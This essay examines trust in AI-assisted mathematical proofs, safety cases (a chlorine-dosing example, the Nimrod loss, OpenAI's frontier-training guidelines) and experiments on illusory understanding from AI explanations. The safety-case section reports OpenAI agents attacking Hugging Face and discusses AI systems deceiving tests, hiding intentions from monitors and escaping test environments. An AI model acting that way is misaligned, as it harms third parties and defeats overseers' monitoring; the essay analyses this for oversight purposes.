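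Trust in these proofs still depends on the checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives a common reason for confidence, that kernels in different programming languages are unlikely to share a bug. But DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, report that Lean had recently accepted invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of a famous open conjecture, and that another checker, nanoda, missed the errors too. They are fierce opponents of formal verification and were already attacking program proofs, with Alan Perlis, in 1979. Even so, their report undermines confidence that rests only on the number of kernels that agree.

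The Riemann checks included a better safeguard. According to Maier, two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal argument that they cannot accept a false proof. People must still trust the assumptions behind that argument and the computers that run the checks. The risk that either is faulty is small compared with the usual chance of error in a new proof of a famous conjecture, so the communities' full confidence seems reasonable.

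### What people understood by December

Maier reports that on 22 November nobody could explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end, including Alpöge, who said he had not mastered large parts of it. An early report of a 250,000-page prose version proved unreliable, and Alpöge later said the figure was a joke. He also wrote that his code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles" (quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*).

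The number theorist Michael Rubinstein began writing an account for human readers with help from three AI systems. The second version, from 22 November, is 265 pages long. Rubinstein explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it derives the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader can therefore learn how the last part of the argument works and which claims it needs, but must rely on the Lean code for proofs of those claims.

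On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of the code with about 76,000 lines, down from the original 17 million. It proves the same five theorems, and Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it. The group also posted a "readable edition" of 300,000 lines. Most of the original code was evidently unnecessary, so the length of the first proof was a poor guide to how difficult its ideas are.

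By December, no journal had yet published a complete human-readable account of the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Maynard said he was "super excited" that somebody had solved the problem, but noted that no human yet fully understood the proof. It was too early to tell whether it contained ideas that mathematicians could use elsewhere. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that mathematicians were working through a rival 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had not used AI. Readers could question Masullo about his argument, but they had no certificate that it was correct.

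### Writing that hides the hard steps

Tao had warned in August that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), he argues that solving a problem is only the first of several stages. Somebody must also verify the solution and explain it clearly. Other mathematicians must then absorb it into their own work and eventually into textbooks, often with a better proof. These stages used to advance together, because a person who could prove a deep theorem usually understood it. AI systems speed up solving and verifying much more than the later stages.

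Better writing may not fully solve this problem. Tao says that current AI systems often dwell on trivial points and hurry past the new ideas, which is close to what Gómez-Serrano said about the Navier–Stokes paper. Tao expects this to improve, but he thinks that a proof can also be too polished. Human authors tend to leave traces of their difficulties, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph they have obviously rewritten several times. Readers can see from these traces where to slow down. If an AI system removes them, the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones, and the text becomes "easy to read and hard to learn from".

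Tao's main evidence is his own struggle, as a young man, with the papers of the mathematician Jean Bourgain. This is weak support for a general claim, since many other readers may have given up. Kempe's argument illustrates the danger better. He used much the same method for a country with five neighbours as for one with four, and the method gave readers no sign that it worked for four but failed for five. Formal checking would have found the mistake, but someone reading a smooth text alongside a valid certificate could still miss which step made the theorem difficult.

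### Certainty first, understanding later

Some mathematicians welcome knowing that a proof is correct even before they understand it. The best case for this comes from Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist who had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs. According to the Lean project's own website, Lean (2026), Johan Commelin led a team that verified the proof with only minor corrections. The team did not fully understand the proof, but used Lean as a guide and simplified it as they worked. A person who deletes part of a formal proof can find out at once whether the rest still works, so she can explore an argument that she could not hold in her head. Sernau's version of the Riemann proof benefited from the same kind of check.

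A certificate also gives mathematicians a reason to study a difficult proof. Most claimed solutions to famous problems are wrong, so few mathematicians would have spent weeks on a badly written 166-page paper that had no certificate.

But Scholze's proof, unlike the Riemann proof, came from an author who understood it and could answer questions. Simplifying a proof also does not always lead to understanding. In 1997 another team reduced the list in the four-colour proof to 633 groups of countries, but still needed a computer to check them. Georges Gonthier's formal proof of 2005 made the theorem more certain but did not make it easier to see why it is true.

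The later stage will happen only if people have the time and a reason to do it. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, and DeMillo and Lipton object that human attention cannot keep up. They also claim that a proof nobody can read is not a proof, which seems too strong, because mathematicians now have excellent reason to believe the Riemann Hypothesis and can build on it. *The Wandering Must Continue* (Park, 2026) more usefully proposes paying mathematicians to reconstruct and simplify major machine-made proofs, with an explanation as the required result.

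Such an explanation would have to match the proof that the machine checked, just as an explanation of a controller would have to match the controller. Suppose the AI system gives the chief engineer a new dosing program with a valid proof that the dose never exceeds 3.6 milligrams per litre of water. A clear one-page explanation describes the program as multiplying the flow by 3.6 and never commanding more than the result. In fact the program can run the pump at up to 3,600 milligrams per second whenever the flow is at least 1,000 litres per second, and it keeps to the limit only because it switches the pump off below that flow.

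The engineer reads the page, concludes that the switch-off has nothing to do with safety, and removes it so that the plant can run at night on 500 litres per second. The dose can now reach 7.2 milligrams per litre. The argument on the page was good but applied to a different program, and the certificate was valid only until she changed the code. She could have found the mistake by rerunning the verifier without the switch-off, but nothing on the page indicated that she needed to.

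## The argument from understanding to justified trust

The chief engineer who removed the switch-off understood the page in front of her, but the page described a different program. Anyone who thinks that understanding a rationale can justify trust therefore has to say what else must be true. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The overseer understands the rationale.
2. Someone who understood the rationale would probably notice a serious flaw in it.
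3. The rationale bears on the claim at issue.
4. No important defeater lies outside the rationale.
5. So the overseer's trust is warranted.

The argument also needs the premise that the overseer has looked for a serious flaw and found none. If she understands a rationale and can see that it is seriously flawed, it gives her no reason to trust the system. Even with this premise, the conclusion is not certain. An overseer who would probably notice a flaw may still miss one, so the controller could overdose the town even if every premise were true.

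### Testing the premises at the water plant

The original controller never adds more than 3.6 milligrams of chlorine for each litre the meter reports, and the meter reads at most 5 per cent high. The chief engineer understands the rationale, while the shift engineer can only recite the figures. But an engineer could be wrong about whether she understands it, because people often overrate how much they understand.

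She would notice some flaws but might miss others. If the rationale had multiplied 3.6 by 0.95 instead of 1.05, she would see at once that a meter reading high must raise the dose, not lower it. She could miss a worse mistake about what "accurate to 5 per cent" means. The calculation uses 5 per cent of the reading, but manufacturers often state accuracy as a percentage of the largest flow a meter can measure. If that maximum is 1,000 litres per second, the meter can read 50 litres per second too high at any flow. At a true flow of 200, it could read 250, and the concentration could reach 3.6 × 1.25 = 4.5 milligrams per litre. The plant could exceed its limit of 4 whenever the flow fell below 450 litres per second.

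The chief engineer could apply, vary and criticise the rationale without spotting this, whereas an instrument technician reading the rationale for the first time might spot it within a minute. So the second premise is plausible only for a reader who knows both the subject and the argument.

Whether the third premise holds depends on what she is deciding. The rationale bears directly on overdosing, but she is deciding whether to connect the controller to the pump. A program that never switched the pump on would satisfy the rationale but leave the germs alive.

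The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. Suppose the plant buys its chlorine as a liquid solution, and the supplier starts delivering a solution that is 25 per cent stronger. The pump delivers the same volume, but the concentration can now reach 3.78 × 1.25, or about 4.7 milligrams per litre. The rationale does not mention the strength of the solution. The delivery note is in the stores office, where the chief engineer has no particular reason to look.

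The plant's meter, pump and program all work as designed, and the supplier has sold a good product. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call this a system failure, one caused by an unexpected interaction between parts that each work correctly. Such failures often happen, they say, because somebody has drawn the system's boundary too narrowly, and in this case the boundary left out the supplier.

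Understanding does help her search for defeaters. If she knows why the cap works, she can extend the relationship $c = 3.6\,r$ to

$$c = 3.6\,r\,p\,s + b,$$

where $r$ is still the reported flow divided by the true flow, $p$ is what the pump delivers divided by what the program commands, $s$ is the strength of the solution divided by the strength the program assumes, and $b$ is the chlorine already in the water. The rationale gives evidence about $r$ and silently sets $p$ and $s$ to 1 and $b$ to 0. The formula tells her to ask about the pump, the supplier and the incoming water. It doesn't tell her the answers, and it leaves out anything she hasn't thought of.

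Strictly, the fourth premise is too strong, since trust can be justified and still end in an overdose. The engineer needs only good reason to believe that no such defeater exists. Asking the technicians, reading the plant's incident log and running the controller under supervision for a month can all provide this, but only to the extent that they would have revealed a problem if there was one. For example, a month of supervised running in summer is weak evidence of what the meter does when it freezes.

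### Where the comparison with proof breaks down

A mathematical proof needs no premise about outside facts. If a conclusion $\varphi$ follows from a set of assumptions $\Gamma$, it still follows when someone adds any further assumption $\psi$:

$$\text{if } \Gamma \vdash \varphi, \text{ then } \Gamma \cup \{\psi\} \vdash \varphi.$$

Logicians call this property monotonicity, and evidence doesn't have it. The controller may be 99.9 per cent likely to keep within the limit given everything in the rationale, but adding the delivery note alone could lower that to 20 per cent.

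Listing the strength of the solution among the assumptions would restore monotonicity. The deduction would then remain valid after the delivery note arrived, but the engineer would have to give up the conclusion because the note would show that an assumption was false. Mathematicians sometimes withdraw results too, as they did with Kempe's, but only because the argument was never a proof. The dosing rationale could have been a good argument before the note arrived and a bad one afterwards.

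Its premises, unlike a theorem, can also become false over time. For example, the 5 per cent limit on the meter's error comes from a calibration, and meters drift.

The word "harm" raises a different problem, because someone has to decide what counts as harm. The limit of 4 milligrams per litre is a precise substitute for the word that suits people who drink the water. But a patient on kidney dialysis can be harmed at much lower concentrations if the clinic does not filter the chlorine out, and someone has to decide whether the controller caused that harm. The terms are even vaguer for AI. Among the risks that a regulator might require developers to keep below a threshold, Wasil and colleagues include AI systems leading to an "unprecedented concentration of power without adequate societal precautions", with a threshold of 1 in 1,000. Two honest assessors could agree on every fact and still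 disagree about whether this had happened.

Mathematicians can also rely on one another, because thousands of people share roughly the same standard of proof and any of them can check the same text. Few people outside the plant will read the dosing rationale, and checking it means going there to test the meter. Its author may also want a favorable conclusion. Aviation and nuclear power have regulators with long experience of such arguments, who partly substitute for a community of checkers, but AI has nothing comparable yet.

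### What carries over from mathematics

According to Avigad, certain habits make long proofs reliable. Several of them also work for safety arguments. Breaking an argument into small steps separates the deduction, which the chief engineer can check at her desk, from the claims about the meter and pump, which she can't. It also makes clear which step the ambiguous 5 per cent belongs to.

A modular argument is easier to keep up to date. The engineer can write the rationale for any meter that reads at most 11 per cent high, rather than for a particular meter. When the plant replaces the meter, the engineer has to check only that the new one meets this requirement, and the rest of the argument doesn't change. That check is enough only if the modules don't affect one another. If the new meter reports less often than the old one, the dose may lag behind the flow, and checking the meter's accuracy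 would not reveal the lag.

Independent lines of support probably matter more here than in mathematics, because a safety argument, unlike a correct proof, is never enough by itself. The plant could install an analyser that measures the chlorine downstream and shuts off the pump at 3.9 milligrams per litre. This would catch an overdose whether it came from the meter, the pump or the solution. The analyser would be much less valuable if the same technician calibrated both instruments against the same faulty standard.

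### The safety case

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation organise arguments of this kind into safety cases. At the top is the claim that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, sometimes with a number attached. American nuclear reactor designs, for instance, must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years, as Wasil and colleagues note. Below the top claim come more specific claims, each resting on further claims or on evidence. A careful author also writes down possible defeaters and either answers each one or admits it as a remaining doubt. Part of a safety case for the dosing controller might look like this:

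| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The program never commands more than 3.6 mg per reported litre | Machine-checked proof | The plant is running a later version |
| The meter reads at most 5 per cent high | Calibration certificate | The 5 per cent refers to the largest measurable flow |
| The pump adds no more chlorine than the program commands | Timed test of the pump | The supplier changes the solution |
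| The incoming water contains no chlorine | Daily samples | A plant upstream starts adding it |

Such an argument is necessary because testing alone cannot establish that a failure is extremely rare. Bloomfield and Rushby say that critical systems typically need to fail less than once in a billion demands. To be 95 per cent confident of that from testing, an engineer would need $n$ tests without a failure, where

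$$(1-10^{-9})^n \le 0.05.$$

This gives about 3 billion tests. At one per second, they would take 95 years, and she would have to start again if anybody changed the design. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers must add "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design removes them. In this tradition, part of the case for safety is that somebody understands the system.

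### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft had been judged safe in a safety case completed the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told a conference of nuclear engineers that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case entirely to the aircraft's manufacturers. The engineers and crews who worked with the aircraft had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40 per cent of the risks, including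 the one that destroyed XV230, had not been properly dealt with.

The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the review as describing a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That assumption gave the people involved a reason not to read closely. The inquiry also found a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that had alarmed nobody. Like the eroding seals on Challenger, the leaks were a visible defeater, but each safe landing made them look less important.

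Nimrod clearly fails the first premise, since the overseers didn't understand the rationale. It also gives some support to the second. The fatal risk was on the list and nobody had resolved it, so a reader who followed the argument could have seen that the conclusion did not follow. The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, goes further and says that a safety case written with proper care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. That judgement is easier to make after a crash than before one, but fuel near a pipe at 400 degrees was not an obscure hazard.

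The people who approved the argument also didn't maintain aircraft, and the maintenance crews, who knew how the ageing aircraft behaved, never saw it. Haddon-Cave therefore wanted front-line staff to have a major role in writing safety cases. He found that a similar complaint had come up years earlier in the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where senior executives said they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were.

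Haddon-Cave also distrusts the diagrams that engineers use to present safety cases, in which boxes of claims branch down to boxes of evidence. He has seen some that were yards long and warns of "a false comfort in complexity". Because the author of a diagram sets out to show that the system is safe, they may look only for supporting evidence. He proposed the name "risk case" to encourage authors to ask how the system could fail. He still considers safety cases invaluable, as long as they are short, easy to understand and written by the people who run the equipment.

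Those recommendations would help a reader understand the case, but they don't make it complete. The dosing rationale is short and clear but omits the solution. Mistakes are hard to find in the detail of a long document, but a short one can leave out inconvenient facts.

### Safety cases for AI

AI developers have adopted the safety case without the understanding that traditionally goes with it. In the June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby call the necessary understanding infeasible at present for systems built by machine learning. They would trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can fully understand. The chlorine analyser and its shut-off are such a guard. If they work, the chief engineer needs to understand them but not the controller.

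This is good advice for a water plant, but it works less well where the guard has to recognise danger in a complicated scene. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car, whose guard may itself need machine learning to detect other vehicles. Guards also need a clear definition of failure, which may not exist for a system that gives advice or writes software.

OpenAI adopted the language of safety cases after a large group of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this ideal an "aspirational north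 star" and concedes that AI is harder to assess rigorously than aviation or nuclear power because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

The guidelines call for evidence that the model behaves as intended, that it cannot escape its test environment and that monitors would detect misbehaviour. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. Several senior managers would review each safety case. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, that each manager should be able to veto the run, and that the leaders responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Before a run, staff would also write dissents imagining how it might go wrong. This addresses Haddon-Cave's worry about people looking only for support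 for their arguments, at least if the dissenters are free to raise unwelcome objections.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the guidelines but thought that following all of them would still not make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system. He was particularly worried about the habit of enumerating risks. This worry concerns the fourth premise, because a list of residual risks can be complete only if somebody has thought of them all, and a very capable system may find routes that nobody has thought of.

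OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November. It also says that the Hugging Face attack showed why OpenAI should not rely on isolated test environments alone. OpenAI now combines several layers of protection, so that others can help if one fails. The engineer's analyser gives the water plant similar protection on a smaller scale, but a faulty meter will not try to fool the analyser. An AI system that worked against its developers might deceive the tests, keep its intentions out of the reasoning that monitors read and look for a way out of its environment. Because all of these would have the same cause, layers that seem independent could fail together.

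Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims Apollo will examine: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims are well chosen and structured like a safety case, but the third depends heavily on the fourth. The evidence that models have not attempted subversion is largely that nobody has detected any, so it is only as strong as the claim that monitors would detect it.

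Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz complains that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The arrangement still begins to build the missing community of checkers, although outsiders will be able to check Apollo's reasoning only against the published evidence.

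Documents will not be enough if nobody has time to think about them. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in October that the problem was its culture rather than a missing rule. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he said that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its practices. Robinson's account is one former employee's view, but Haddon-Cave found much the same in an organisation with far more rules.

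### Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

Safety cases often end with a very small number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a number is the probability of harm if the argument is sound. The overseer wants the probability of harm, full stop, and this also depends on what happens if the argument is flawed:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm}\mid\text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{harm}\mid\text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed}).$$

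Suppose a safety case claims a risk of 1 in a million. The overseer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 per cent chance of harm if it does. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) = 0.000001 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0001,$$

or about 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the authors refined their calculation until the claimed risk was zero, the overseer's figure would hardly change.

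The effect is largest when the claimed probability is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist speaking about the Large Hadron Collider put the chance of a black-hole disaster below $10^{-40}$. Even if the chance of a flaw in the argument behind that figure were one in a billion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a billion, the total would be $10^{-18}$, which is $10^{22}$ times larger. So $10^{-40}$ is not a sensible estimate of the risk, though the risk may well be negligible.

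Ord and colleagues use rough evidence to estimate how often arguments are flawed. One statistical model suggests that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations in hospitals involve a dosing error, even though such errors can be fatal. Neither figure applies directly to a safety case, but both suggest that a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw is a very optimistic estimate.

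They also divide soundness into three parts: the background theory must be adequate ($T$), the model of the particular situation must be adequate ($M$), and the calculation must be correct ($C$). Treating the calculation as independent of the rest gives

$$P(\text{sound}) = P(T)\,P(M\mid T)\,P(C).$$

At the water plant, the theory describes how dissolved chlorine mixes, the model covers the meter, pump and solution, and the calculation is 3.6 × 1.05. If their probabilities of being correct are, say, 0.999, 0.99 and 0.999, the chance of a flaw is about 1.2 per cent. A machine-checked proof of the calculation would reduce it only to about 1.1 per cent, because most of the doubt is about the model.

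One objection is that the overseer has to invent these numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have nothing better than imprecise and disputed expert judgements, and that the engineers who worried about Challenger had no large statistical trials either. When doing nothing is also a choice, somebody has to work with rough figures. That seems right, as long as nobody treats the result as more precise than the estimates behind it. The probability of harm given a flaw is especially uncertain, since a controller can be safe even when the argument for its safety is bad.

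In reply to another objection, Ord and colleagues agree that uncertainty can lower the risk in general, but if the claimed risk is already minute, almost any alternative is higher. They also argue that the possibility of error does not make the situation hopeless, because adding a second, independent argument makes it less likely that every argument is flawed. If each has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw and either alone would establish the risk of 1 in a million, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk falls to about 1 in 500,000. If the arguments share a premise with a 0.5 per cent chance of being false, the total risk is at least about 1 in 20,000.

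The formula also shows how much understanding is worth. Suppose that one in ten rationales like the engineer's has a serious flaw, that a reader who understands them notices nine flaws in ten, and that she never rejects a sound one. If she finds nothing wrong, the remaining chance of a flaw is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9} \approx 1.1\%.$$

With the same 1 per cent chance of harm given a flaw, her reading has cut the risk from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,000. A reader who noticed only half the flaws would have cut it to about 1 in 1,900. Understanding has greatly reduced the risk, and the reduction may be enough for the chief engineer if her present dosing system is worse.

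It would not meet the illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggest for AI-enabled biological weapons. On the same assumptions, three readers who each independently noticed nine in ten flaws would reduce the risk to about 1 in 500,000. But readers of the same rationale are not independent when it omits the fact that would reveal a flaw. All three could understand the dosing argument completely and still not learn from it that the supplier had changed the solution.

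## How people come to think they understand when they do not

Relying on a rationale is much safer when it has been read by someone who notices nine flaws in ten, but only if she has understood it. She usually judges whether she has understood it by whether it makes sense to her. Psychologists have found that this sense of understanding often misleads people, especially about how things work.

### Explaining a zip

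*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, including everyday objects such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower scores. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

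Participants rated their own understanding both times, so the drop in their ratings doesn't measure how much they understood. But they knew no less about zips after trying to explain how one works, so at least one of their two ratings must have been wrong.

Other researchers have since reported the illusion in experts, novices and children. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, ran two studies with 48 children in each of three school grades, the youngest in kindergarten. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. Part of the fall in self-rated understanding may therefore be a general loss of confidence. An engineer who fails to explain how a zip works may become less confident that she understands her flow meter, without learning what she has got wrong about it.

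Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) attributes this to properties specific to explanatory understanding. People can check whether they know the capital of Australia by trying to name it, but a mechanism has parts within parts, so it is harder to tell when an explanation of one is complete. Rozenblit and Keil also suggested that people rarely have to explain mechanisms, and that when a device is in front of them they mistake what they can see for what they know.

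People may also answer an easier question than the one they face. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks, "How does this work?" She wants to know what to press, not how radio waves behave. Because English uses the same words for both questions, knowing how to operate the speaker can feel like knowing how it works. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes a similar confusion in people who watch a physics video, understand what happens and assume they also understand why.

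The chief engineer at the water plant could make this mistake about her flow meter. Many meters measure only the speed of the water and multiply it by the cross-section of the pipe, so they read high when the pipe is partly empty. In a half-full pipe, the meter would report about twice the true flow, and the overdose could be as large as with the stuck meter. If she had used such meters for years without learning how they work, she would have no reason to ask whether the pipe always runs full.

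### What the feeling of understanding is worth

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the feeling of understanding is poor evidence that an explanation is right. Chemists who wrongly explained fire by phlogiston, for example, presumably felt that they understood it. Trout attributed the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think we could have predicted an outcome once we know it. An explanation of a known result can therefore feel better than it is.

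Stephen Grimm partly defends the feeling of understanding. People tend to have it when an explanation fits what they already believe, so he thinks it can be a reliable guide for someone whose background beliefs are accurate. The phlogiston theorists went wrong because their background beliefs were inaccurate. On this view, an instrument technician's sense that the dosing argument is right is more reliable than the mayor's.

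But accurate beliefs are not enough if they are incomplete. The chief engineer's beliefs about her meter may all be true, and the argument may fit them, but she may not know the one fact that would undermine it. Grimm's defence therefore helps most when the reader already knows the relevant facts, and an overseer often can't be sure that she does.

C. Thi Nguyen argues that people use the feeling of clarity to decide when to stop investigating a matter, because nobody can investigate everything. This saves time, but it also lets a manipulator end an inquiry early by making ideas feel clearer than they should. The manipulator has an advantage over an honest author, who has to be accurate as well as clear. Conspiracy theories, one of Nguyen's examples, give their followers an easy explanation for almost anything.

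Clarity can have this effect without any manipulation, as Tao's worry about over-polished proofs suggests. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) raises a similar worry that some scientists may stop looking once they have a plausible and satisfying explanation. For an overseer, stopping early is probably the most damaging effect of feeling that she understands. The fact that defeats a safety argument often lies outside it, like the delivery note for the stronger chlorine solution, and she will find it only if she keeps looking after the argument makes sense.

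### Experiments with AI explanations

Rozenblit and Keil's participants overestimated their knowledge before they tried to explain it. An overseer's position is different because she has just received an explanation. In 2021 Michael Chromik and colleagues studied people without technical training who had seen explanations of an AI model's individual decisions. The participants felt they understood the model, but became less confident when the researchers tested them.

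Explanations written by language models can strengthen the feeling of understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts of the kind specialists use to explain an AI model's predictions. One was a picture of a circuit board with the suspicious area highlighted. Each participant saw every chart both with and without an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol, and rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the AI model works and one about trusting its prediction.

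The texts raised the average rating for understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and the average rating for trust from 3.76 to 4.01. These effects are small to moderate relative to how much the change varied between participants ($d_z$ = 0.47 and 0.39). In a statistical model, the gain in reported understanding accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26-point gain in trust.

Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants understood the models any better. They acknowledge that their results fit either a real improvement in understanding or an illusion of it. The texts also contained more than explanation. The one about the circuit board mentioned a study in which such highlighting had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. A reader could reasonably trust the prediction more after seeing that result, without learning anything more about how the model works. Reported understanding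 also rose most for this chart, by 0.53 points.

Higher trust is a problem only when the predictions are wrong. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied this case by giving 205 people 40 questions each, with an AI system's answer and explanation for every question. Ten of the answers were right. The other 30 were wrong, and the researchers had a language model write a persuasive explanation for each. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based it on. The study did not measure understanding.

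Participants said they had judged about 65 per cent of the answers by the explanation. On those questions they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, with average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59. Where they said they had relied on their own knowledge, they rated wrong answers 4.47 and right ones 5.76, a difference of 1.29 points. Across all the questions, the difference was about 0.37 points.

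Trust also varied by subject. In mathematics and logic, participants rated their trust in wrong answers at 3.95 on average and in right ones at 4.98, so they seem to have noticed some of the bad reasoning. In biology and medicine, they trusted wrong answers more than right ones, at 5.10 compared with 4.76. A reader can find a bad inference in the text itself, but usually needs medical knowledge to recognize a false medical fact.

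Neutral explanations were generally more persuasive than flattering or sympathetic ones, and adding citations and statistics made explanations more persuasive in nearly every subject. The most successful of 126 combinations of features raised trust in wrong answers to 0.91 points above trust in right ones, though picking the highest result probably inflates that figure. Fan and colleagues' results still give an overseer reason to worry about text that looks like competent professional writing. She may be wary of flattery, but she can't treat a neutral tone and citations as warning signs, because a safety argument should have both.

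### Reasons for and against an answer

If a one-sided explanation persuades people too easily, an obvious response is to show them the other side too. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult science and mathematics problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They recruited people who had finished high school and so knew some of the material but would struggle to solve the problems.

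Each participant judged whether an AI system's answers to eight problems were right. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers paid 25 cents for every correct judgement. They divided the participants into five groups of 25, and each group saw different material with the answers. One group saw the reasoning trace, which is the text the AI system generated while working out the answer, and another saw a summary of it. The last column of the table is the difference between the other two columns, in percentage points.

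| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| Reasons for it | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| Reasons for and against it | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
| Full trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, and the full trace widened it as much as reasons on both sides did. Palod and colleagues therefore draw too sharp a contrast when they conclude that only two-sided reasons helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while traces and one-sided reasons merely persuaded them. The two-sided reasons did produce the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, which matters most to an overseer. But each group judged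 only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54 to 47 per cent amounts to about seven answers and could easily be chance.

Even with reasons on both sides, participants accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. Suppose that one rationale in ten has a serious flaw, and that a reader accepts flawed and sound rationales as often as this group accepted wrong and right answers. The chance that a rationale she accepts is flawed is then

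$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.469}{0.1 \times 0.469 + 0.9 \times 0.677} \approx 7.1\%.$$

For the reader who notices nine out of ten flaws, it was about 1.1 per cent. The chief engineer should do better than a high-school graduate with an exam problem, but she can't assume she is the better reader just because the argument seems clear.

The researchers measured how accurately participants judged the answers, but they relied on self-reports to assess understanding. After each problem, they asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI system reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided explanations, even though a different AI model had written these afterwards to justify answers it had not produced. They said yes for only 56.5 per cent of the reasoning traces, which may also be unfaithful but at least come from the process that led to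 the answer.

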